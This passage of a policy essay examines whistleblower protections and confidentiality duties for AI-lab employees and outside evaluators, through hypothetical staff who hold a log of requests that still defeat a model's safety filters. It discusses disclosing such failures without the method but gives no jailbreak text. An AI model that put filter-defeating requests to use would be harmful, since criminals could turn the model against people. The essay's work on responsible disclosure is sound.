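The law also covers only some kinds of danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If Tom finds a jailbreak that lets a criminal use the model to attack hospitals, that risk seems to fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition, however large the possible damage, because a person would be directing the attack.

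Tom would have a stronger case if the company had broken the law. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Every employee, covered or not, may report a suspected violation of these rules. If the company had skipped a test it committed to in its framework, Tom could report the omission without showing that anyone was likely to die.

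LawAI also doubts the penalties are adequate. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, though a successful lawsuit could cost far more. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights, but found the protections inadequate overall.

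### Federal and European protection

No known general federal law protects people who report dangers at AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Existing protections depend on what is being reported. For example, securities rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which helps if a company has misled investors about safety.

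The Defend Trade Secrets Act has a more useful exception for red-teamers. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception covers contractors and consultants, so an outside evaluator could use it. It wouldn't protect someone who reported a lawful but dangerous practice or posted the secret online.

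The European Union protects a wider range of people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, former workers and job applicants, and extends some protection to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The directive was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers may go public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. But the directive, too, mainly covers breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that no rule addresses.

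### When a secret is both dangerous and embarrassing

Suppose the 300 requests in Petra's log still defeat the filters six months after managers told the public they had fixed the problem. The log is evidence of a safety failure, and if the confidentiality rule kept her from telling anybody about it, the company could go on misleading its customers. But if she published the log, anyone could misuse the model.

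The solution is to disclose the failure publicly without disclosing the method. Someone who can check the requests needs the whole log, but customers and legislators need to know only that the filters failed, how serious the failure was and whether the company has fixed it. Security researchers have long handled software flaws in a similar way. They tell the maker privately, give it a set period to repair the flaw, and then publish if it does nothing.

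Petra might begin with the internal channel, because the company's engineers can repair the filters fastest. If the managers who misled the public also control the investigation, she needs an authority outside the company. California's *SB 53* requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. It exempts those reports, and whistleblower reports from covered employees, from the state's public-records law, so officials can read the technical details without having to release them on request.

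Confidential reporting protects the dangerous details better than it serves the public's interest in knowing about the failure. LawAI notes that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when no law has been broken. A confidential report could therefore lead to no action. A better channel would have technical staff who could reproduce the problem, a deadline for the company's answer, and a duty to publish a short account that leaves out the method. It would also accept reports from contractors and former staff.

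Developers could apply the same division to outside evaluators. A contract could let the developer remove details that would help an attacker, but not let it remove the evaluator's conclusion, and an independent person could decide disputes. OpenAI instead required approval of METR's whole text.

### A sound departure

The best time to explain duties that outlast a job is before someone accepts the job. The US Energy Department tells its intelligence staff during hiring, employment or offboarding whether the post-employment rules cover them, according to its *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees*. ODNI's directive also requires written notice when staff leave a covered post and a signed acknowledgement before they go. An AI developer could do the same for confidentiality, but Petra should be able to keep a copy and take legal advice before signing anything new.

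When Petra resigns, her manager and the security team list everything she can access and end her access to unprotected models and exploits the same day. They let her spend the notice period on a handover and less sensitive work. Someone outside her team reviews her recent downloads, because Ding made his last copies shortly before he left Google. They tell her about the review, which they do for everyone leaving such a post.

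She returns her equipment and checks her phone, home computer and personal accounts for company material. If she finds the saved exploit, she should be able to report it without being treated as a thief. The company then arranges its return and deletion and records what happened. It also fixes the weaknesses she knew about, starting with the most dangerous.

The exit conversation should use examples from the departing employee's work. She may tell her next employer that she tested browsers and led a team, but not which requests defeated the filters. She may use her general methods, but not the company's test set. The conversation should make just as plain that she can report wrongdoing or danger to the authorities, and that her earned pay and shares don't depend on her silence.

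Such reminders don't always work. CyberPoint repeatedly warned its staff about licences, and the three men went to DarkMatter anyway. But the warnings made it difficult for them to claim later that they hadn't known about the licence rules, which matters because the arms-export offence requires a wilful breach.

Petra should also leave with the name of someone she can call if a recruiter approaches her months later. Recruitment for espionage may look like an ordinary job offer. DarkMatter was a real company that offered higher pay for familiar work. Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* tells how another American, David Evenden, came to work in the same programme. Someone in their position might want to ask that contact who the real client is and whether the work needs a licence.

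US intelligence agencies can now give former staff a written opinion on whether a proposed job falls under the restrictions. A company's contact could give Petra less formal advice about which old secrets the new work might involve and when she should consult a lawyer or the FBI. The contact shouldn't have the power to approve or refuse the job, because in California that would come close to a non-compete, and it would give Petra a good reason not to call.
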